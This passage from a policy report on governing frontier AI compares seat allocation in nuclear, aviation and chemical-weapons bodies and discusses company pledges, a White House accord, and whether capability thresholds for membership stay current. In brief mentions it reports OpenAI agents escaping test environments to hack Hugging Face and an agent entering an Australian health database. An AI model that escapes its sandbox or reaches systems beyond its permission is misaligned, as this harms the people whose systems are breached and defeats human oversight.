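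If an AI body also adopted the nuclear agency's wording on source materials, that wording would cover chips, and the Netherlands and Japan would qualify without training frontier models. DR Congo could claim a seat under the same wording. The nuclear agency's experience suggests that DR Congo would get a rotating seat at first and lose it later.

An AI body modelled on the aviation one would need new categories of seats. The first might be for states of chief importance in frontier AI, and the second for states that contribute most to shared facilities, such as testing institutes, incident databases or computing power for researchers. The second category is the most useful idea to borrow from any of these bodies, because a state without a frontier developer could earn a seat by doing work the rules depend on. The United Kingdom could seek one on the basis of its AI Security Institute, which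 tests frontier models, even if DeepMind were counted as American because of its owner.

The United States and China would probably both win seats in a secret ballot, as they do in aviation, but neither could be sure of it. The United States has restricted chip exports and said it opposes global regulation of AI, and a majority of the 193 states could hold that against it. A government that took this risk seriously might refuse to join.

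The chemical weapons formula would include nine of the eleven states on the loose list through its 16 industrial seats. Six of the eleven are in the Western group, which has five such seats, and five are in Asia, which has four. The remaining two could take ordinary regional seats. The other seven industrial seats would go to Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, which have no states on the list. That is a generous share for exposed regions, and the states in those seats would have some expertise even without a frontier model.

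Applied to AI, all three rules would give seats to many states with very little capability. By the UN scientific panel's figures, the eight states below the United States and China in a top ten would together hold at most about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A list of ten made more sense for nuclear technology in 1957, when capability was also unequal but several countries were building reactors and mining uranium on their own.

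Somebody would also have to choose how to measure which states are most advanced. States rank differently on training computation, model performance, data centres and chip production, and the nuclear experts of the 1990s could not agree on how to combine such indicators. An AI body could ask the UN panel to publish the figures each year, so that at least the members who benefit would not be doing the measuring. The panel's co-chairs have avoided policy recommendations, and might object to a task that decides who gets which seats.

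### Proposals that borrow from these bodies

Most published proposals borrow the functions of these organizations but cover the allocation of seats in much less detail. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits of projects above a certain size. They did not discuss who would govern it. A month later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI decided not to recommend such an agency for the time being.

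Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, drew instead on ICAO, the aviation agency, which audits how well states oversee aviation and does not license individual airlines. Their proposed International AI Organization would similarly certify whether a state's regulation of AI met international standards. Members could refuse to trade in AI-related goods with states that failed. This approach suits frontier AI in one important respect, because inspectors would deal with governments, which would remain responsible for regulating their own companies.

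Ho and colleagues also discussed a standard-setting body on the aviation and nuclear models. They warned that technical change might outrun its standards.

The nuclear analogy is flawed because the most powerful members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board face few of its inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, whereas rules for frontier AI would apply mainly to the states holding the reserved seats. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model, because all its members gave up the weapons and the states with the largest chemical industries also have the most plants open to inspection.

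### Private companies and fast change

Most airlines and chemical plants are private, and governments made the aviation and chemical weapons systems work by holding each state responsible for the firms on its territory. Under the chemical weapons convention, a member must set up a national authority, declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and let inspectors in. So the fact that AI capability belongs to companies does not by itself show that a seat for the state gives no control over it, which is a common objection.

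The objection is stronger when it is about information. Aviation officials can count an airline's flights, and chemical inspectors can weigh what a plant makes. A government may not know what its AI companies have trained unless its law requires them to report it. Its delegate would then vote on limits while knowing less than the firms being limited. The test for reserved seats would also be less reliable, because a country's most capable model may be unreleased.

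AI capability is also harder to locate. An airline has a home country and a chemical plant stays in one place, but an AI company can have its owners in one state, its researchers in another and its computers in a third. A Gulf state could rise in a ranking of computing power within a couple of years by buying American chips, but a seat earned that way would depend on another member's goodwill, because a US export decision could push the state back down the ranking.

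The speed of change is the more serious problem. The nuclear board's one-year term lets it name a different top ten every year, but the names have hardly changed. Incumbents would have even more to lose in AI, where the rules could affect very profitable companies. A three-year term like the aviation council's is long for a field in which a new developer can reach the front in less time.

Changing the number of seats is slower still, because all three bodies have their numbers written into treaties. The aviation agency needed almost ten years to add four seats, and the nuclear agency has failed to add eight in 27 years. In the 1980s Spain proposed a formula that would have avoided this problem by enlarging the nuclear board as membership grew. The aviation Assembly has more limited flexibility. Its treaty fixes the total, but members decide at each election how many seats go to each category,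 and in 2022 they moved a seat in the middle of the voting.

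## Frontier AI companies as participants in rule-making

Governments hold every reserved seat in the nuclear, aviation and chemical weapons bodies. Taken literally, the principle that capability holders should make the rules would seat some companies ahead of most governments, because OpenAI and Anthropic can train a frontier model and almost no government can. In 2026 the heads of these companies advised the UN Security Council, made public pledges about the pace of their own work and signed an accord with the US president, with a different degree of power over the result each time.

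### Advice to the Security Council

France, which held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2026, called a meeting on frontier AI for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The four briefers were Yoshua Bengio for the UN's scientific panel, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face.

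Amodei asked for common standards for testing models and for narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) says he also wanted international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

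The UN Security Council had heard a similar message in July 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told it that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Three years later, the companies were still asking governments to act.

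DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to a different concentration of power, one that covered the technology as well as the rules. She said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. As an elected member of the Council, DR Congo had a vote there, unlike the companies, but the Council was hearing evidence and had no rule to vote on. Her complaint applies better to company headquarters and to Washington, where DR Congo has no vote.

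The companies therefore had an advisory role at the Council. Its provisional rules of procedure let it invite competent people to supply information, but those people take no part in its decisions. Some members wanted to keep it that way. According to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador insisted that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be between governments. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Still, whoever chooses the witnesses has some influence over which concerns a council takes up, and all three companies invited were American.

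### Pledges on pace and outside evaluators

Eleven days before the Council met, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

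Both men repeated the theme at the UN. Amodei said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. Altman said OpenAI had already slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

Each company has set its own rule on the pace of development, and nobody outside it decides how much slowing is necessary. Coordinating across the industry would require competitors to reach an agreement, which raises a legal problem. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even sharing safety information directly could break US antitrust law, and he concludes that companies need an intermediary. An agreement to hold back new products would look much more like a cartel. The companies would probably need a government's permission,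 and the government could then set conditions.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

Companies had made a stricter promise in May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including American, Chinese, French, South Korean and Emirati firms, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

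METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that only twelve of the twenty signatories had published policies. The companies also chose their own thresholds and could change them. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition weakens the pledge in a close race, the situation it was meant for.

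A 2025 California law made part of the voluntary Seoul commitments mandatory by requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies still write the frameworks, and the law does not specify how strict they must be.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

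The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangers, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, during training and deployment, and prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

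The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Its terms on outside audits are firmer than those of the Seoul text, which asked companies only to explain what part outsiders played. But its published terms set no risk level at which a company must stop and do not address pace, although Amodei had called for pacing seventeen days earlier.

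The accord looks like a bargain between the companies and their host government. The companies made promises, and a president who had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation endorsed what he called "tremendous self-policing". The companies set the rules, because they decide what counts as an adequate control and help choose who checks it. Nobody represented the people exposed to the risk, in the United States or elsewhere.

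Their choices may also affect competitors that never signed. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct for other companies. A court deciding whether a smaller developer was careless might compare that developer with the six.

The government has since begun to specify some of the terms. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. By early December, its officials had met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

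### The case for a formal role

Companies have information that a government's delegate may lack, and they are the first to learn when a test goes wrong. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australian officials can investigate their own computers, but they need OpenAI to explain what the agent was doing and whether others like it are still running.

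Companies also control deployment. A treaty body might take months to restrict a model, while the developer can withdraw it within hours. Ball lists several safeguards for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, including research on keeping models under control, monitoring users for illicit requests and giving governments access to models before release. A rule may have no effect in practice if the engineers find it unworkable.

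Finally, a developer can apply one safety policy to customers in a hundred countries, whereas their legislatures would take years to pass similar laws. For states without developers, a binding promise from a company might even be worth more than a promise from the company's home government, which could change after an election.

Ball proposes that a legislature authorize the government to license and supervise several private governance organizations. A frontier developer could choose to join one, which would check whether it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (having to compensate people it wrongfully harmed) when the harm came from a customer misusing its model. Developers that did not join would remain under ordinary law. Ball wants several organizations so that they compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking,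 and he thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly.

The proposal applies to the whole company, so it would also cover unreleased models. This is an advantage in a fast-moving field, and Ball notes that developers now update their models' internal settings almost weekly. But competition between certifiers can reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid for credit ratings on their mortgage securities and could choose among the agencies, which rated many of the securities too highly. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the scheme's success would depend heavily on them.

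The incentive is also weakest where the harm is largest. A lawsuit over an engineered pandemic would bankrupt any developer long before it compensated the victims, so protection from that lawsuit is worth little more to the company than protection from a much smaller one. A person hurt by a customer's misuse would lose a claim against the developer without having had any say in the exchange. The legislature that made the trade would not even represent victims abroad.

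### The case against, and the replies

The usual objection to letting frontier AI companies help write the rules is that they might make them too loose, or so demanding that only large companies can afford to comply. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is worried that companies could use the rules to entrench their position, much as states that hold the capability could.

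Defenders of a formal role reply that the companies already influence the rules, and that a public seat with published votes is better than a private meeting. The White House accord partly supports them, since outsiders don't know who proposed which clause. But this argument justifies publishing what companies tell governments, and does little to justify giving them votes. Companies with a formal seat would also keep lobbying in private.

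A second problem is whom the companies answer to. In many countries, voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk. Company directors answer mainly to shareholders, who gain from a successful gamble and can lose no more than their investment if it fails. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders, and not the people exposed to the danger, can sue to enforce that balance.

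Opponents also say that a company's host state already speaks for it, so seating the accord's six signatories beside the American delegate would give one country seven voices. The Security Council session complicates this objection because Washington did not speak for Anthropic there. Amodei asked for common global testing standards, and Kratsios opposed global governance shortly afterward. However, Anthropic's independence depends on American law and politics. A Chinese developer would have much more trouble contradicting its government in public, so if companies had seats, American companies might express several distinct positions while Chinese companies repeated their government's.

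Objections to frontier AI companies taking part in rule-making are strongest against giving them a vote and weakest against requiring them to give evidence. Other international bodies have separated voting from giving evidence in several ways.

### How other bodies include non-governments

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, goes furthest in giving non-government delegates a vote. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a country's employer and worker delegates often vote against each other. Governments must choose the non-government delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organizations.

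Adopting a labour convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast, or 499 if all 748 delegates vote. Governments have only 374 votes, so they cannot adopt a convention if all the employers and workers vote against it. Employers have 187 votes and would need another 63 from governments or workers to reach the 250 needed to block a convention. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it.

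Outvoting the industry can leave a convention with few ratifications. At the 1996 International Labour Conference, the employers' group withheld its support from a convention on people who work from home. The conference adopted it anyway, but only about a dozen states have ratified it in thirty years. Many other labour conventions also have few ratifications, so employers' opposition is probably not the whole explanation.

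The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets companies join as sector members. They pay an annual fee, sit on study groups and draft technical standards alongside governments. Only states vote on treaties, but companies take part in the union's faster procedure for approving standards without regulatory or policy implications.

Observers have less power still. At the UN climate conferences, business groups, environmental organizations, trade unions and others may attend many meetings and speak if the chair allows it, but they have no vote. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty is stricter towards industry, requiring its parties to protect their health policies from the commercial interests of tobacco companies.

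| Body | Who takes part besides governments | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | Employers and workers from every member state | Half of all conference votes |
| International Telecommunication Union | Companies and other organizations that pay a fee | Drafting, and a part in approving some technical standards |
| UN climate convention | Registered observer organizations | May attend and sometimes speak |
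| WHO tobacco treaty | Health organizations as observers | May attend and sometimes speak; governments must guard against industry influence |

The ILO model would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Every country has employers, but very few have frontier developers. Malawi, for example, would have to leave its developer seat empty or give it to a local company that resells American models. If the world's leading developers instead formed a single group, perhaps ten companies would hold a quarter of the votes, and they could easily agree on their position beforehand. The model also assumes that employers are independent of their government. After the Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954, Western employers objected for years that the manager of a state factory was not an employer in their sense. Similar disputes would follow over Chinese AI companies.

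### Which form suits a catastrophic-risk rule

Setting a limit on frontier training requires deciding how much danger to accept and how to measure it. Companies have no special claim to decide how much danger is acceptable, since their expertise does not tell them how much risk other people should bear, but they are indispensable to measuring it. Sector membership therefore fits best, with companies helping to write test methods and incident report forms while governments vote on the limits.

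The chemical weapons treaty is a somewhat encouraging precedent. In the years before governments concluded it, chemical companies opened their plants for trial inspections and advised negotiators on how to check a factory without exposing its trade secrets. The industry helped design a strict inspection system without a vote on the ban.

Measuring danger is harder to separate from accepting it in the case of AI. If a committee of engineers decides that a model passes when it fails to help a novice make a pathogen in ten attempts, the committee has also decided to accept the risk that an eleventh attempt would succeed. The telecommunication union reserves its fast procedure for standards without policy implications, and few frontier AI standards would qualify under that rule. A committee that includes companies would need other members able to challenge them and a duty to publish disagreements.

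Companies should also have obligations that sector members of the International Telecommunication Union don't. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council by choice and decided what to tell it. A body responsible for catastrophic risk would need the power to summon a developer and require it, under legal penalty, to answer questions about unreleased models. International organizations rarely have such power over a private company, so the host state would have to provide it. On this point, giving companies a formal role and working through governments would have the same practical result.

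### Who would sit opposite the companies

Workers can balance employers in the ILO because they have unions, with members, money, staff and the ability to strike. People exposed to frontier AI have no equivalent. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) would include communities that host data centres, workers in the data supply chain, users, and populations exposed to wider risks. It also reports that communities near data centres often say companies consulted them without listening. These groups have little in common beyond being affected. Residents worried about their water supply, for example, may have no view on biological weapons.

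Some frontier AI companies have consulted the public themselves. Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), Cohen and Suzor argue that the company usually keeps control of such exercises because it sets the agenda and decides what to do with the answers. They name three conditions for effective public challenge to a company: people able to organize, power divided among separate bodies, and access to independent information. A panel meets none of these conditions if the developer recruits it, briefs it and can ignore its answers. Anthropic's panel also excluded people outside the United States.

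Trade unions are the obvious candidates because they are organized and international, but their members' main concern about AI is employment, and unions have no particular expertise in pandemics or loss of control. Campaign groups know more about catastrophic risk, but many depend on a few donors, some of whom made their money in AI.

Organizations that would have to deal with an AI disaster may be better placed to help make the rules. Hospitals, public health agencies, electricity companies and banks are already organized in most countries, employ technical staff and would be among the first targets of an AI-enabled attack. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is to consult critical infrastructure providers along with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An international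 body could give seats to similar groups from every region.

Such members would have their own interests. Hugging Face spoke to the Council as the victim of an attack, and Delangue used the occasion to recommend open-source models, which his company hosts. He also argued more broadly that the biggest risk is the unequal distribution of powerful AI between companies and between countries. Wagner's complaint was similar, and she could back it with a vote.

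Giving seats to hospitals and utilities would still leave out people whom neither serves, including many in the poorest countries. Their only available representative is usually the government of a country without a frontier AI developer, such as DR Congo. Its delegates would need their own technical staff to question a company's evidence. Otherwise, they would have to take the developers' word.

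## How the spread of AI capability unsettles a fixed membership

The climate convention's list of industrialized countries was badly out of date within about 14 years. A list of frontier AI states could be out of date within one year, because capability may spread to states outside the group. The group's rules would not cover developers there. The first members can also use their position to keep newcomers out long after those states have qualified to join.

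### How far open models trail closed ones

Most leading American AI companies keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through services the companies control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. Publishing weights is probably the fastest way for frontier capability to reach new countries.

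Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at about three months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured only hacking skills. It compared earlier closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six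 to ten months.

That narrowing may not last. The institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months as of October. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with the British result, because a model that matches the best available in February can be well behind the best available in June.

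The leading open-weight models come from China. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test of hacking skills, according to The Decoder. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have notable AI developers, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk.

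Only a group that included China could try to slow the spread by restricting the release of weights. Even that group could not undo a release. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and run it where nobody can monitor them.

### A threshold set in April 2025

Suppose that at the end of April 2025 a group of states had defined a capability holder as any country with a model at least as good as the best one then available. On Epoch AI's index that was OpenAI's o3, with 147.27 points. The table applies this fixed threshold at three dates, along with a relative test that admits any country with a model within 8 points of the current leader.

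| End of | Best model | Best Chinese model | Members, fixed threshold | Members, relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, 147.27 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.86 | United States | United States, China |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.21 | Qwen3-235B, 145.81 | United States | United States, China |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.35 | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | United States, China | United States, China |

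Under the fixed threshold, China would have qualified in January 2026, about nine months after o3 came out, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with a score of 148.22. By the end of April, models from Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax had also passed the threshold. The delay was fairly typical. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. France would not have come close, as Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135.43.

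The result depends on small decisions about measurement. One edition of the index lists Google DeepMind's models under the United States alone, while another lists them under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Under the second, Britain would have joined in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, two months before China. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for o3 is 144 to 154, so China could reasonably have claimed a seat in July 2025, when Alibaba released a model that scored 145.81.

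A different index might have changed the list more. Stanford's AI Index concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed" and that a Chinese model briefly matched the best American one in February 2025 (Business Today, 2026). A list based on that comparison in that month would have included China from the start. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, notes that the choice of tests can greatly change the measured gap, and that the standard tests run models in simpler setups than the coding tools their developers train them to use.

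Kimi K2.5 is also an open-weight model, so from January 2026 anyone with enough computing power could run a model above the threshold, whether or not their country was on the list. Counting the countries where developers work makes sense for a rule on training, but a rule on misuse has to consider where people can use the capability, which had spread from one country to potentially all of them in nine months. It may spread further within each country, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

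### The nuclear cut-off of 1 January 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Any other state could join only by promising to have no nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is very hard to change, because an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. South Africa built a handful of weapons after the treaty's 1967 cut-off, dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

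The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a weapon before 1967. Because that date had already passed, no government could gain recognition by rushing to test. A 1975 cutoff would have given governments a reason to hurry. A threshold for AI that gave members a vote or access to chips would create the same incentive, and countries might subsidize a large training run to get a seat.

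The cut-off also has drawbacks. India had to choose between disarming and staying out, and it stayed out, so its weapons programme was never subject to the treaty. The five recognized states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons. Many governments without them see this as a broken bargain, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

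Still, the closed list did not ruin the treaty. Only four more states have acquired and kept nuclear weapons since 1967, and most of the others joined and complied. A fixed list was workable because nuclear weapons are expensive, their materials are hard to make, and a new nuclear state appeared only about once a decade. A fixed list of states with frontier AI would go out of date much sooner.

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

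India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven supplier governments began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus.

For decades India faced rules it had no part in writing. In 2008, after American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to trade with India's civilian nuclear industry, and India agreed to follow the Group's export guidelines. India therefore had most of a member's obligations but no vote.

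India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. China led the opposition, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India replied that France had belonged to the Group for years before it joined the treaty in 1992. In 2025 India, with more than twenty power reactors, was still outside the Group, while Malta, which has no reactors, was a member.

China had joined only in 2004, so admitting newcomers does not guarantee that they will admit others. The consensus rule made the problem worse, because a single member could keep India out. China may also have had reasons unrelated to the treaty, including its rivalry with India and its close ties with Pakistan, which applied in the same year as India.

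The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses which of the most advanced states sit on it, but it at least included India from the start. An AI body could combine the worst features of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group if its first members defined capability by a past date and then required unanimity to admit anyone else.

### Chip rules and the fear of gatekeeping

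Chip export controls can keep others from acquiring frontier AI capability. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. A company that cannot buy an advanced chip can often rent time on one in another country, and the new rules restrict such rentals by Chinese companies.

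The rules also affect countries they do not target. A data centre operator in Malaysia could lose Chinese customers because of a decision Malaysia had no vote in. In January 2025 the Biden administration had gone much further, with a plan that sorted all countries into groups. Eighteen allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to advanced American chips, while most other countries, including India, Israel and Singapore, would have faced limits on how many they could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the plan that May.

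Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, had this kind of power in mind when he warned against gatekeeping. Jahangir and Hendrix report that he feared a small number of countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, complained more broadly that regulation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Unlike Milei, who objects to the limit itself, Dar would presumably accept one if the right people set it.

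Dar's objection is fair, but it applies to some restrictions more than others. A ceiling on training that binds American and Chinese companies as strictly as Pakistani ones is not meant to keep anyone behind, though it preserves the leaders' existing advantage. A rule that lets the leaders continue while denying chips to others is gatekeeping, whatever its stated aim. Most proposals fall in between. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, would stop everyone's frontier training but let two states decide who may buy chip-making equipment.

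Restricting chips also helps by delaying the spread of capability, which gives a small group more time in which its rules still cover nearly every frontier developer. But the same restrictions protect the members' lead, so outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose they serve, and the members themselves may disagree about it.

### Whether concentrated chips solve the problem

Defenders of a fixed list reply that the spread of models matters less because computing power remains in few hands. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the biggest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Few newcomers could match that spending, and chip factories are in even fewer hands. A list based on chips and computing power would therefore probably change slowly, even if the ranking of models changed every few months.

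The argument is persuasive for rules on training the next generation of models but weaker for existing models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over 1% of its estimate for Grok 4, an American model released about six months earlier, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. If Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, some of the computation behind their results took place in the United States, but the capability still spreads beyond it.

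Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so control over chip factories offers little protection against cheap attacks. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

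The concentration of chips makes the membership list less likely to go out of date, but it also helps existing members keep the list as it is, since American export decisions could determine which states pass a test of computing power.

### Keeping the list current

One remedy is to make a state a member when one of its developers passes a published score. Governments and companies might then train models for the test if membership brought privileges, or keep their best models unreleased if it brought inspections. A company that wanted to avoid the rules could likewise stay just under a limit based on computation. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act, though nothing suggests that DeepSeek was aiming for this.

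The organization that keeps the index would have some power over membership. Three editions of Epoch AI's index give o3 scores of 147.27, 147.06 and 146.76, small differences that could decide a close case. A body using the index would need to specify the edition and method in advance.

The relative test in the table avoids a threshold that goes out of date, but it can expel members. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a country that stopped improving would fall 8 points behind in about seven months. In April 2026 China was inside the margin by only a quarter of a point, so one strong American release could have removed the state whose cooperation the group most needed. A sensible version would let members stay for several years after they last qualified.

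Periodic review leaves more to judgement than an index does. Velasco and colleagues proposed it for their core group of AI summit participants, and named 16 possible members, including India, Singapore, Spain and the European Union. None of the 16 is in Africa or Latin America. Reviewers can consider things an index misses, such as expertise in regulation, but sitting members can abuse the process by postponing the review or interpreting the criteria in their own favour. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, held every five years, have never changed the list of nuclear-weapon states. For AI, it would be better for outside experts to review membership every year, with their findings taking effect unless a large majority of members voted to reject them.

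Under automatic admission, any state that met the criteria would join without a vote, so no member could veto a candidate, as happened to India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. States could abuse this by qualifying with models developed elsewhere. A government could download an open-weight model, train it a little more and present it as its own. It is already hard to decide which country a model belongs to, since Epoch AI's table lists under China a DeepSeek model that the company built on Meta's Llama, an American model. A state could also attract a developer's headquarters with low taxes, as some countries do with shipping companies. The criteria would have to cover where the company did the training and who controlled it, which requires inspection.

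Automatic admission could also bring in a state that other members refuse to work with, such as one under Security Council sanctions. Members would want an exception, but could then misuse it to exclude rivals. Requiring a two-thirds vote to use the exception would make such misuse harder.

An expiry date forces incumbents to ask for their privileges again. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. This gave states without nuclear weapons leverage in 1995, and they obtained new promises on disarmament. But they also agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and have had no comparable opportunity since. Incumbents can therefore escape an expiry date by making concessions once in return for permanent renewal. They can also let the agreement lapse when its limits become inconvenient, which would be dangerous if it were the only restraint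 on frontier training.

It would be safer for the reserved seats to expire while the safety rules stayed in force. If members failed to agree on a new list, the universal membership would elect people to the empty seats, so incumbents who stalled would lose their reserved seats. Combined with automatic admission, this would also prevent incumbents from excluding a newcomer by doing nothing. It would not stop the United States from using its control over chips to keep that newcomer from qualifying.

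## Designs that give all states a voice and frontier states heavier duties

Governments can give states different obligations without fixing a list of members. In a tiered design, all states help to set the aims of the rules, and a state's duties grow with the capability of the developers and data centres on its territory. In the autumn of 2026 about thirty governments signed a text that points toward this design, though they left most of the details open.

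### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

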